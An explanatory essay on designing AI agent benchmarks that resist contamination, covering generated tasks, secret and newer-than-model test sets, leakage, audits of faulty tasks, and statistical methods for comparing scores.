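WebForge's generator sets seven aspects of difficulty, including how many pages the agent must go through and how much reasoning the task needs, and combines them into three overall levels. All 14 model setups that Yuan and colleagues tested did worse at each higher level. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of them, scored 86.4%, 82.1% and 58.0%.

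PARAMETR-Bench's difficulty levels did not get steadily harder for two strong models, which scored lowest on the hard setting, as intended, but higher on medium than on easy. The test used only two seeds, so the higher medium scores may be due to chance. They may also come from the scoring, because the harder settings contain more data and a single mistake therefore loses a smaller share of the marks.

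Making a problem larger can make it easier. In BeyondBench's cryptarithmetic puzzles, where letters stand for digits in a sum, the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that longer words give the solver more structure to use. Accuracy on Sudoku fell much more sharply, from 80–90% on 4×4 grids to below 10% on 9×9 grids. An evaluator who used only those two sizes would struggle to compare models of intermediate ability.

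A large problem may also exceed a limit unrelated to planning. The standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 8 discs take 255 moves and 12 take 4,095. Srivastava and colleagues estimate about 12 tokens per move and leave out problems whose answers wouldn't fit in the model's output. An agent's action limit has to be well above the length of the shortest plan.

The size parameter can also reach a limit. One task in *WeightBench* requires tracing a network's logic through 3 layers at the first level and 9 at the second. The third level would need 27, which exceeds the current cap of 24 layers.

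ARC-AGI-3 warns against building a game around one mechanic and making it harder by enlarging it. Its later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. In the household game, this would mean combining locked rooms with carrying limits. Adding a hundred rooms instead would mostly make the plan longer.

Differences in difficulty also make it hard to compare scores on generated and fixed benchmarks. Srivastava and colleagues report that models scoring over 90% on fixed benchmarks such as GSM8K, a school mathematics test, get only about 50% on "equivalent" generated ones. They conclude that fixed benchmarks overestimate reasoning. But their chart compares the fixed benchmarks with BeyondBench's hardest problems, which include Sudoku and logic puzzles. Scores may be lower only because these problems are harder than school mathematics.

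### Grade against the generated answer

The correct answer is available when the generator creates a task, so the generator can also write the marking scheme. In one PARAMETR-Bench task, the agent estimates redshifts, which astronomers use to work out how far away galaxies are. The developer wrote one template for checking whether the agent's value for a given galaxy lies in a given range. For each new task, the generator fills in the galaxies' names and the ranges from the data it has produced, and a language model marks each criterion as passed or failed.

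Generating the marking scheme along with the task keeps the two consistent, but an error in the generator affects every marking scheme it produces. Reviewers therefore have to test the generator itself, for instance by solving a sample of its tasks by another method, rather than correct one bad question at a time as they can with a fixed benchmark. The model that marks the answers can also be wrong. PARAMETR-Bench used a second model to mark the same answers and found only small differences between the two sets of marks, although both models could share a bias.

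When a task changes something in an app, a program can grade it by reading the app's data. DigiWorld's checkers query the database after the run. OpenApps compares the whole final state with the intended one, so an agent that books the right flight but also sends the customer's card details to a stranger would fail. This comparison can also reject harmless differences, such as a capital letter in a calendar entry, unless the generator allows for them.

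### A public generator is also a source of training data

The most serious objection to generated tasks is that a model developer can also run the generator, producing as many practice tasks with answers as they want. Fresh seeds then stop the model from recalling particular tasks, but it may still have learned the format from practice.

Generating practice runs this way is cheap. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) describes 29 artificial websites built from explicit maps of their pages and of what each click does. The researchers generated 11,663 verified runs for about four cents each, or less than $500 in total. They used the runs to train agents and also recommend the websites as a benchmark.

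Gandhi and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence of how this can affect scores. They used reinforcement learning to train three small models on generated command-line tasks, then tested the models on new tasks from the same generator and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a human-written benchmark. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Generated tasks: before | Generated tasks: after | Terminal-Bench 2.0: before | Terminal-Bench 2.0: after |
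|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 | 53.3 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 42.6 | 59.0 | 1.1 | 6.7 |

An evaluator who tested Qwen2.5-7B only on fresh seeds would conclude that it had become five times as good at using a terminal. On the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, it solved about one more than before. Some of this difference must come from the difficulty of Terminal-Bench, since even Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 42.8% of it. A model could get much better at ordinary terminal work and still fail nearly all of those tasks. On a third set of tasks that included general software engineering, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 3.9% to 8.5%.

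Other projects report that skills learned from generated tasks carry over further. *Tmax* (2026) found that training on generated terminal tasks also helped on other tasks and with other scaffolds. Training on AutoWebWorld's runs improved agents' performance on real websites, and in *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), training in fictional worlds generated from rules produced capable search agents. Training on a generator can therefore teach a useful skill as well as a format, but an evaluator can't tell from a high score on fresh seeds how much of each the agent has learned.

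The skill may also not transfer to other games. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trained an agent on a small version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. On a larger version with two boxes, it beat an agent trained directly on that version. But what it had learned was hard to transfer to FrozenLake, a different grid game.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that training on many similar puzzles has already affected its two earlier benchmarks, which ask for the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning and repeat. After millions of puzzles, most test items would resemble something the model had practised. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt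 contained only numbers. This is good evidence that Gemini knew the format, but it doesn't establish that Google generated puzzles to train it.

Srivastava and colleagues accept this consequence. They claim only that their design prevents models from memorising exact problems, and they consider learning a general strategy from similar problems legitimate. That is reasonable for a claim about solving Sudoku, but not for one about planning in unfamiliar settings.

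PARAMETR-Bench's developer has started an experiment that could detect memorised seeds. In 2026 he published one set of seeds and the data they generate, to maximise the chance that future models train on them. He has kept a second set private, from the same generator and at the same difficulty. If a later model does better on the public seeds than on the private ones, it has probably memorised something about the public seeds.

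The experiment can't produce a result until developers have trained new models on that data. It is also small, with only 16 tasks in each set. If scores on similar tasks had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the public set's average would have to be about 14 points higher for the difference to be statistically significant. The comparison also can't detect training on the generator, because that would raise both scores equally.

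### Withhold rules, mechanics or whole families of tasks

To detect format exposure, the evaluator has to keep some of the generator's features secret. For the household game, the evaluator might publish a version with locked rooms and carrying limits but withhold the rule that the study locks when the agent puts down the key. The evaluator would then compare scores under the public and secret rules, using tasks with equally long shortest plans. A large drop under the secret rules would suggest that the agent had learned routines for the public ones. The instructions have to state the new rule, or the agent needs a fair chance to discover it, because otherwise its score would depend on luck.

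*AlgoBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming. Its software generated 598 new variants of algorithmic problems, with slow but simple programs to check the answers. The researchers tested seven language models and found cases where the models reused the template of an old solution.

A stricter test withholds entire families of tasks. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition whose organisers published the 16 Procgen games and built four more for the evaluation. An agent that had learned only the published games would have had no practice with the rules of the other four.

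ARC-AGI-3 withholds most of its games. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 are public, 55 are for evaluations that the organisers run and 55 are for competitions. The foundation behind the benchmark now argues that private tasks should differ in kind from public ones, not just in their details. It considers two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Evaluators could apply the same test to a generator's rules.

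The public ARC-AGI-3 games quickly stopped being informative. In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1% on the benchmark. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that by July, coding agents had come close to the maximum score on the 25 public games. Two of the models tested were released after the games became public and may have been trained on material about them. The researchers hid the games' names, but a model could still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves. They therefore claim only that the agents have mastered the public set.

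Procedural generation saves much less work when whole task families are withheld, because a generator can vary the rules its designers thought of, but someone has to invent each new family. People designed the ARC-AGI-3 games by hand in a dedicated studio, and the ARC Prize Foundation says that coming up with ideas was often harder than programming them.

### What generated tasks leave out

A generator can vary only what its designer has turned into a parameter. PARAMETR-Bench's developer notes that procedural generation suits data analysis but not much of the rest of science, such as deciding which experiment to do next. It suits software maintenance even less. The Django login issue depends on years of design decisions, and an agent has to find the right place among hundreds of thousands of lines of code that people wrote for other reasons.

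Some designers add realistic disturbances. WebForge's websites have pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and slow connections, which other artificial websites often lack, so they better test whether an agent copes with ordinary nuisances. But a generator produces these disturbances too, and an agent trained on its websites can learn to dismiss the generator's pop-ups.

A generated task suite can be difficult without being realistic. AutoWebWorld tested two agents on 25 tasks from two of its artificial websites, and both did worse than on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites. This suggests that the artificial tasks weren't too easy, but the agents could also have failed because the tasks were hard in ways that real websites aren't. A better check of realism is to run several agents on both the generated suite and a small set of real tasks, then compare how the agents rank on each.

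Realistic generated environments are also expensive to build and run. D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld's 15 apps by hand, and the suite covers only Android phones. They attempted each sampled configuration 20 times, so testing just one configuration of each of the 387 templates takes 7,740 runs per model. Evaluators with less money can sample fewer configurations, but they should cut colour themes before they cut different plans.

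## Keep tasks out of training by secrecy or by date

A generator can't produce a codebase like Django's, so evaluators who want realistic tasks have to use ones that people have written. These tasks stay out of a model's training only if their owners keep them secret or if they are newer than the model. Even a secret or new task can be familiar in other ways, since a bug report filed this morning can resemble thousands of old ones. Evaluators therefore have to decide first what the agent must not have practised.

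### Match the hold-out to the claim

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argue that the more general an ability a benchmark claims to measure, the more its held-out tasks should differ from the training tasks. They distinguish four levels of generality and checked how many of 17 agent benchmarks had held-out tasks appropriate to their level. The table applies these levels to the household game.

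| Claim about the agent | What to withhold | Example | Benchmarks that did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can do one kind of task in familiar conditions | New instances | The apple is on a different countertop | 1 of 1 |
| It can do one kind of task as conditions change | Instances unlike those in training | The commands have new names | 3 of 6 |
| It can do any task in one domain | Whole kinds of task | The agent has practised moving and heating things, and must now repair a lamp | 1 of 8 |
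| It can work in any domain | Whole domains | The agent must now shop online | 0 of 2 |

The count is generous because Kapoor and colleagues included developers who only said they would add a suitable hold-out. The researchers often had to guess which claim a benchmark was meant to support, because its developers hadn't said. A random split of ALFWorld tasks supports only the claim in the first row.

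WebArena had no held-out tasks. It consists of 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit and an online shop. The leading agent in 2024, STeP, solved 35.8% of them, more than twice as many as the best agent in the original WebArena paper. STeP's developers had written routines for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, to open a Reddit user's profile, the agent added `/user/` and the person's name to the web address. That routine breaks if the site changes its addresses, and it doesn't help on other sites.

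STeP's advantage came from knowledge its developers put in the scaffold, not from training a model on the tasks, so an evaluator also has to hide test tasks from the people who write scaffolds. The ARC Prize Foundation saw a similar effect when it hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of its public games and then tried the scaffolds on other games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one scaffold helped on only some new games. On two games outside the original three, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one and left it at 0% on the other.

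*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends withholding whole environments as well as tasks. It suggests training an agent in one environment and testing it in another, either with no further preparation or after a few demonstrations.

### Collect tasks newer than the model

Developers report and fix bugs every day, and a program can turn those fixes into test tasks. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, describe how they did this with Python projects on GitHub:

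1. They downloaded about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues. Filters kept those that resolved a single issue, changed the project's tests and met several other conditions, which left about 153,400.
2. A language model read each project's installation files and wrote instructions for setting it up, then corrected them if the installation failed. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
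3. As for SWE-bench, software ran the tests before and after the human fix. It dropped tasks that had no fail-to-pass test or whose fix broke another test.

This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects. The benchmark uses 294 of these tasks, and its developers run every model themselves five times in the same simple scaffold.

Their leaderboard marks a result as possibly contaminated if it includes issues created before the model's release. The release date is a cautious cut-off because a model's training data normally ends earlier. It is also safer than the developer's stated end date for the main training data, since later stages of training can use newer material.

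*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark built only from issues created since January 2024. Its first release contained 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, based on issues created up to April 2025, and the team planned to add new tasks every month. A fixed starting date protects against exposure only in models trained before it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, came out in February 2025 and could have trained on many of the 2024 fixes. Its success rate was about the same for issues from each quarter, so it showed little sign of having memorised the older ones. By late 2026, every task in the first release was older than the leading models.

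Zhang and colleagues also limited package installation to versions available at the time of the original bug, to stop newer packages from breaking old code. The limit also keeps an agent from downloading a later release that contains the fix. Fixes are public as soon as a project accepts them, so an evaluator still has to block the web during the run.

### Compare new and old tasks with care

With the same scaffold and settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents may be overfitted to SWE-bench. But the two sets also differ in difficulty. Human reviewers screened SWE-bench Verified, but not SWE-bench-Live, for clear issues and fair tests. The average human fix in SWE-bench-Live changes about 103 lines, compared with about 33 in SWE-bench, and the agent's success rate fell below 10% for fixes of more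 than 100 lines.

Comparing two versions of a model on both sets avoids part of this problem, because any difference in difficulty between the sets affects both versions. Badertdinov and colleagues tested two releases of DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks, January 2025 | New tasks, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2 | 19.1 | 21.9 |
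| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7 | 21.7 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | – | 31.1 | 26.7 |

The March release was 4.5 points better than the December one on SWE-bench Verified but slightly worse on the newest tasks, so some of the improvement may have come from exposure to SWE-bench. GPT-4.1's lower score on the newer tasks would also fit exposure, because all the January issues were older than the model. However, judging by the published percentages, there were only about 117 tasks from January and 105 from March and April, so differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

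Automatic collection also lets in more faulty tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to predict people's quality judgements for SWE-bench Verified. Its predictions of whether an issue was clear were 79% accurate, but always giving the more common answer would have been 80% accurate. It did better on whether the tests were fair, with 67% accuracy compared with 56% for the more common answer. An evaluator can use the model's predictions to choose which tasks people should review first, but not to replace human review.

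### Old projects stay familiar

A new issue usually concerns old code. If someone reported another fault in Django's login function tomorrow, no current model could have memorised the fix, but a model could have learned the function, the file it is in and how Django's developers write tests.

Of the tasks in SWE-bench-Live, 216 come from projects that SWE-bench also uses. The best combination of agent and model solved 22.96% of these and 18.89% of the rest. The difference is not statistically significant, but it may understate the benefit of familiarity, because the SWE-bench projects had about three times as much code on average and agents generally did worse in larger projects. But Liang and colleagues found that, on new issues, models named the faulty file about as often in other popular projects as in SWE-bench's projects. It is therefore uncertain whether familiarity with SWE-bench's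 projects still helps on new issues.

An evaluator can reduce this kind of familiarity by using projects that began after the model's training ended, though few such projects will be large. It is easier to report scores for well-known and obscure projects separately. Neither approach rules out semantic duplicates, because a new bug in one project may need the same fix as an old bug in another.

Testing agents on new issues doesn't rule out practice with the task format either. Badertdinov and colleagues published their 21,336 tasks partly so that developers could train agents on them, so an agent may have practised on thousands of tasks in the same format as the new ones. High scores on new issues are good evidence that an agent can fix GitHub issues, but weak evidence that it can plan in unfamiliar settings.

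### Who holds secret tasks, and how they leak

Secret tasks can stay useful for longer than new ones if the evaluator can test a model without revealing them. This is difficult with commercial models because an agent sends its observations to the model's provider at every step. The evaluator can keep the hidden tests and the reference solution on its own computers, but the provider receives the task and, if the agent succeeds, a working solution.

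For this reason, the ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models only on its 55 semi-private games and keeps the 55 competition games for a few trusted partners. Under its testing policy, the foundation requires providers to agree not to retain any test data, and it turns off web search, which could put task material on the web. The foundation acknowledges in the policy that some semi-private material may still leak over time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports the same risk for the 120 semi-private puzzles in the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2.

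In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, even for customers with an agreement that it would keep nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that Anthropic promised not to train new models on this data. The change still led ARC Prize to decline to run its verified tests on the model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, so the public had no verified score for one of the leading models.

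The competition games are better protected. Entries run without internet access on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their systems before they receive official scores. These rules exclude models that run only on a provider's computers, such as GPT and Claude, so the most secure set of games can't be used to test the commercial models that many people most want to know about.

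ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games, since a narrowing gap could mean that semi-private material has reached developers. That check depends on knowing which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, while the testing policy describes them as harder. Outsiders can't resolve the contradiction because they can't see the semi-private games. The check also stops working once a model scores close to 100% on both sets.

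Sometimes a model developer holds the secret tasks itself. OpenAI created GDPval, a test of professional work, and published only some of its tasks. The news site EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. An outside evaluator can't test the model on the hidden tasks to fill that gap, or confirm that those tasks never reached the teams that train OpenAI's models.

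### The rise and retraction of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, after finding memorised fixes and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. Its tasks are longer and come from both public and private repositories. Most published scores, however, are for the 731 public tasks, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited the public tasks and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) to be broken, and the engineers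 judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The true figure could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks the filter had passed. It could also be lower, because the engineers knew the filter had flagged every task they saw, which may have made them more inclined to find a fault.

Some of the faults lower scores because, as in SWE-bench Verified, some tests require details that the instructions leave out, and some instructions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Others raise scores because the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the first review did so in 4.1%.

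These figures allow a rough check on the 80.3%, or 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, an agent that passed every sound task and every task whose tests check too little would pass 551, so the best agent must have passed at least 36 others whose tests or instructions were unfair. By the first review's count, it must have passed at least 26. The agent may have guessed what those tests required, remembered it or found it during the run.

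The faults were there throughout the eight months, so they can't explain the rise by themselves. Better models, exposure in training, answers found during the run and better scaffolds could all have contributed. In the simple model of an inflated score, s = r + (1 − r)g, a score of 80.3% could mean that the agent recalled nothing and solved 80.3% of the tasks by its own work. It could also mean that its true success rate was still 23.3% and it recalled 74% of the tasks:

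0.743 + 0.257 × 0.233 ≈ 0.803

Every combination between these extremes gives the same score, so the rise alone can't tell us how much the agents improved.

Other evidence makes the second extreme very unlikely. Anthropic's screen for memorised patches reduced Claude Mythos Preview's 24-point lead over an older model on SWE-bench Pro by at most 3.5 points. Run-time leaks may matter more, since Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 14 points when Jain closed them. To estimate more precisely how much each cause contributed to the rise, an evaluator would have to run the old and new models in the same sealed environment, on both the public tasks and equally difficult secret ones. If the new models improved much more on the public tasks, exposure would be a likely reason.

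OpenAI could carry out its audit only because the tasks, tests and reference solutions were public. If a secret set had the same faults, only its holder and the holder's partners could find them.

### A hidden set with a public format

The coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 had secret test sets but a well-known format, and the public puzzles were provided for developers to practise on. A version of o3 set a record on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained that version on 75% of the public training set.

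Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code unprompted. Secrecy can't prevent this kind of format exposure, because the model could know the code without having seen any of the secret puzzles.

The secret games in ARC-AGI-3 work differently from the public ones but share their format. Every game uses a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours, with at most seven kinds of action and an easy first level. A developer could generate thousands of games like this and train on them. ARC Prize tries to avoid rewarding such preparation by testing general-purpose models for its official results, but it can't see what those models trained on.

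Scores rose quickly. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in a standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's memory features. In December, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a scaffold that used those memory features.

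The scoring method makes the early models look worse than a simple count of completed levels would. For each level it completes, an agent receives

score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. There is a cap for agents that beat the baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels also count for more.

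Some of the rise came from scaffolds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, scored 17.5% with one scaffold and 98.0% with another.

Memory features can't help an agent that can't work out a game's rules, so these scores are strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can work them out. It also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the results don't show how much it benefited from practice with similar games. ARC Prize could test this by changing the colour numbers, the grid size and the names of the actions in its secret games. If the score stayed about the same, familiarity with those parts of the format would be a poor explanation for it.

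The competition offers a different kind of evidence, because entrants have to publish their systems. The winner scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Faisal. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard using an open model. The entry learned each game's rules during play and recorded them in files, without training on the test games. Outsiders can inspect a system like this for routines written specially for the format, but the open model's training data may still be unknown.

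### What it costs to keep tasks fresh

Writing original tasks is slow. ARC Prize designed each ARC-AGI-3 game by hand, then had ten members of the public try it. A game could go into the benchmark only if at least two of them completed it. About 500 people took part, and they were paid $115 per session plus bonuses. If each came once, the session fees came to about $57,500, not counting bonuses or the developers' wages.

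Coding tasks also take a lot of work to build, even when their material already exists. Zhang and colleagues note that Multi-SWE-bench, a set of 1,632 tasks in several programming languages, took 68 expert annotators about a year. For another dataset, SWE-Gym, setting up the environments alone took over 200 hours. Automatic collection avoids most of this work but leaves more faults for reviewers to find. After its audit, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, which would improve quality but cost more.

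The tasks then have to be replaced. ARC Prize plans a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, but the best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 99.9% in about six months. A benchmark of new issues goes out of date with every model release, because a fair comparison between an old model and a new one can use only tasks newer than both. The evaluator therefore has to keep rerunning the old model for as long as its provider offers it.

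Kapoor and colleagues calculated in 2024 that one run of a coding agent on the full SWE-bench could cost over $8,000, and they said such costs were why researchers rarely repeat their runs. ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000, but every published run of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games cost more, from about $17,000 to almost $50,000. In the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no extra reasoning and 17.5% with a little. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so we can't tell whether the difference is real.

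Secret and new test sets are also small because they are expensive. If an agent solves half of 55 pass-or-fail tasks, its score has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. More tasks would narrow the margin, but each task run on a commercial model is exposed to that model's provider.

Other researchers can't fully reproduce the results. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and replays of individual runs, but nobody else can repeat a test on the secret games without access to them. A benchmark that changes every month has a similar problem, because scores from January and June come from different tasks. Evaluators can reduce the problem by numbering each version of the test set and publishing its tasks once they retire it. Others can then look for faulty tests and check old scores, although by then newer models may have trained on the tasks.

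## Choose a test set for the claim, compare the scores and report them

Every way of building a test set has drawbacks. For example, outsiders can't easily check secret tasks, and new tasks are soon old enough to appear in training data. An evaluator should therefore start from the claim they want the score to support. The table compares five designs, assuming the agent can't look up answers during the run.

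| Design | What a high score rules out | What it leaves open | Realism | Cost | Can others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public fixed tasks | No form of exposure | Memorised solutions, practice with the format | High | Low | Yes |
| Perturbed tasks | Dependence on the cues that changed | Memory that survives the change, practice with the format | Fairly high | Moderate, mostly for checking the changes | Yes, with the altered tasks |
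| Tasks newer than the model | Memorised solutions to these tasks | Familiar projects, similar bugs, practice with the format | High | Moderate, but never ends | Yes, until newer models train on them |
| Generated tasks | Memorised instances, if the seeds are new | Routines that fit the generator's rules | Usually low | High to build, low per task | Yes, with the code and seeds |
| Secret tasks | Memorised solutions, if nothing has leaked | Practice with a public format, faults that outsiders can't see | Up to the designer | High | Only with the owner's help |

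Publishing a set of tasks can move it from one row of the table to another. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) released 860 coding tasks in monthly batches with ready-made environments. Anyone can now repeat tests on these tasks, but models trained later may have all of them in their training data.

### Match the design to the claim

The easiest claim to support is that an agent can do the tasks in the test. If a company will only give the agent those tasks, a fixed, public test set is enough, and it doesn't matter whether the agent memorised the solutions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to a driving theory test whose questions are public. The only statistical uncertainty is how much the agent's results vary from run to run.

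To claim that an agent can do new tasks of the same kind, the evaluator needs tasks newer than the model, secret tasks or tasks generated with new seeds. The interface can stay the same, because the claim allows for practice with it. Perturbed versions of old tasks are weaker evidence. *CleanScore* (2026) trained a model on 100 school mathematics questions, then tested it on those leaked questions and 100 others. Accuracy rose by 24 percentage points more on the leaked questions than on the others when the leaked questions kept their original wording, and by 17.5 points more when they were reworded. After training, the model scored 61% on the original wording and 57% on the new wording, so comparing only those two scores would have missed most of the inflation. *LeakScale* (2026) also found that exposure still helped in all eight of its tests with reformulated tasks. Neither experiment used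 agents.

To test whether an agent can plan in an unfamiliar setting, evaluators need tasks with rules and names that the agent hasn't practised. They can produce these tasks with a generator that has some of its rules withheld, and use a small set of secret, realistic tasks to check whether agents rank in a similar order on tasks from outside the generator. A high score on public fixed tasks can't by itself show that an agent can plan in an unfamiliar setting.

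Practice with a format can also distort the ranking of models. One remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that the results can depend heavily on the choice of practice data, and proposes a method that needs no separate training set. Both methods require an evaluator who can train the models. Equal practice makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the setting unfamiliar.

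### Is the drop on fresh tasks real?

Suppose an agent solves 70% of 500 public tasks and 60% of 110 fresh ones. The drop could be due to chance, and the standard error measures how much chance variation to expect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas. For a score p on n pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two separate sets, it is

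√(0.7 × 0.3/500 + 0.6 × 0.4/110) = √(0.00042 + 0.00218) ≈ 0.051

or 5.1 percentage points. Dividing the drop by its standard error gives

z = 0.10/0.051 ≈ 1.96

which only just reaches the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 20 points. If the agent had solved 67 of the fresh tasks instead of 66, z would have been 1.79.

The small fresh set contributes 84% of the variance, so adding old tasks would hardly reduce it. The standard error would still be 4.7 points with an unlimited number of old tasks, but 3.0 with 500 fresh ones. The control for SchrodingerRepo, the tool that disguises repositories, had only 110 tasks.

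### When pairing and repeated runs help

Wang explains pairing with an example about exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both take the same exam, the 10-point difference is stronger evidence that the second student is better. An evaluator can pair each task with its disguised version, or pair two agents' results on the same task, but can't pair old tasks with fresh ones because they are different tasks.

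Suppose an agent solves 77 of 110 tasks in their original form and 66 in disguise. Treated as separate sets, these results give a standard error of 6.4 points and a z of about 1.6. Now suppose the evaluator checks each task and finds that the disguise turned 14 successes into failures and 3 failures into successes. The paired standard error is

√((17/110 − 0.10²)/110) ≈ 0.036

and z rises to about 2.8. The same 10-point drop is now clearly significant.

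*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the benefit of pairing for a real benchmark with 84 main tasks in the game-building program Roblox Studio. For a typical pair of models, the smallest difference that could be reliably detected was 9.2 points with pairing and 18.3 points without it.

Repeated runs reduce a different source of error, the random variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each setting. Scores from identical settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst runs. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. In one Django task, the outputs of two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched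 a whole folder and succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These figures apply only to the tasks in the test and don't account for the chance that another sample of tasks would have favoured the other agent.

In an example where an agent's chance of passing ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, Miller calculates that running each task twice instead of once lowers the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times lowers it by half. No number of runs can lower it by more than two thirds. If this example held for the comparison of old and fresh tasks above, four runs per task would reduce the standard error from 5.1 to 3.6 points. The benefit is smaller when an agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails each task. In Turkel and colleagues' data, the model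 passed either all or none of its 16 attempts in more than half of the model-task pairs.

When estimating one agent's ability, adding tasks usually reduces error more than adding runs. On the 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the choice of tasks gave margins of error of 3.3 to 5.5 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.9 from reruns. Wang finds that when two models' results are paired by task, run-to-run variation is often the larger source of error, because pairing removes much of the effect of task difficulty. On a set of 164 programming exercises, pairing lowered the difference needed for significance from 11 points to 8, and pairing with repeated runs lowered it to between 2 and 4. Evaluators should therefore prioritise reruns when comparing two similar agents on the same tasks, and new tasks when comparing scores on old and new tasks.

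### Tasks from one repository or template

The formulas above assume that each task is independent evidence. If an agent finds one project's code easy to navigate, it may succeed on most tasks from that project, and ten such tasks then provide less information than ten from different projects. With m tasks from each project, and a correlation ρ between results within a project, n tasks are worth about

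n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If the 110 fresh tasks came from 11 repositories and ρ were 0.2, they would count as 39. The standard error in the example would rise to 8.1 points and z would fall to 1.2, even if the 500 old tasks were fully independent.

Miller found that correcting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on a test with 9,622 reading questions about only 588 passages. The correction isn't always large, though. Turkel and colleagues' 84 tasks share 11 game worlds, and the correlation within each world was about zero. An evaluator should measure this correlation for each benchmark or draw the tasks from many sources. Badertdinov and colleagues, for example, drew their benchmark's 294 tasks from 169 repositories.

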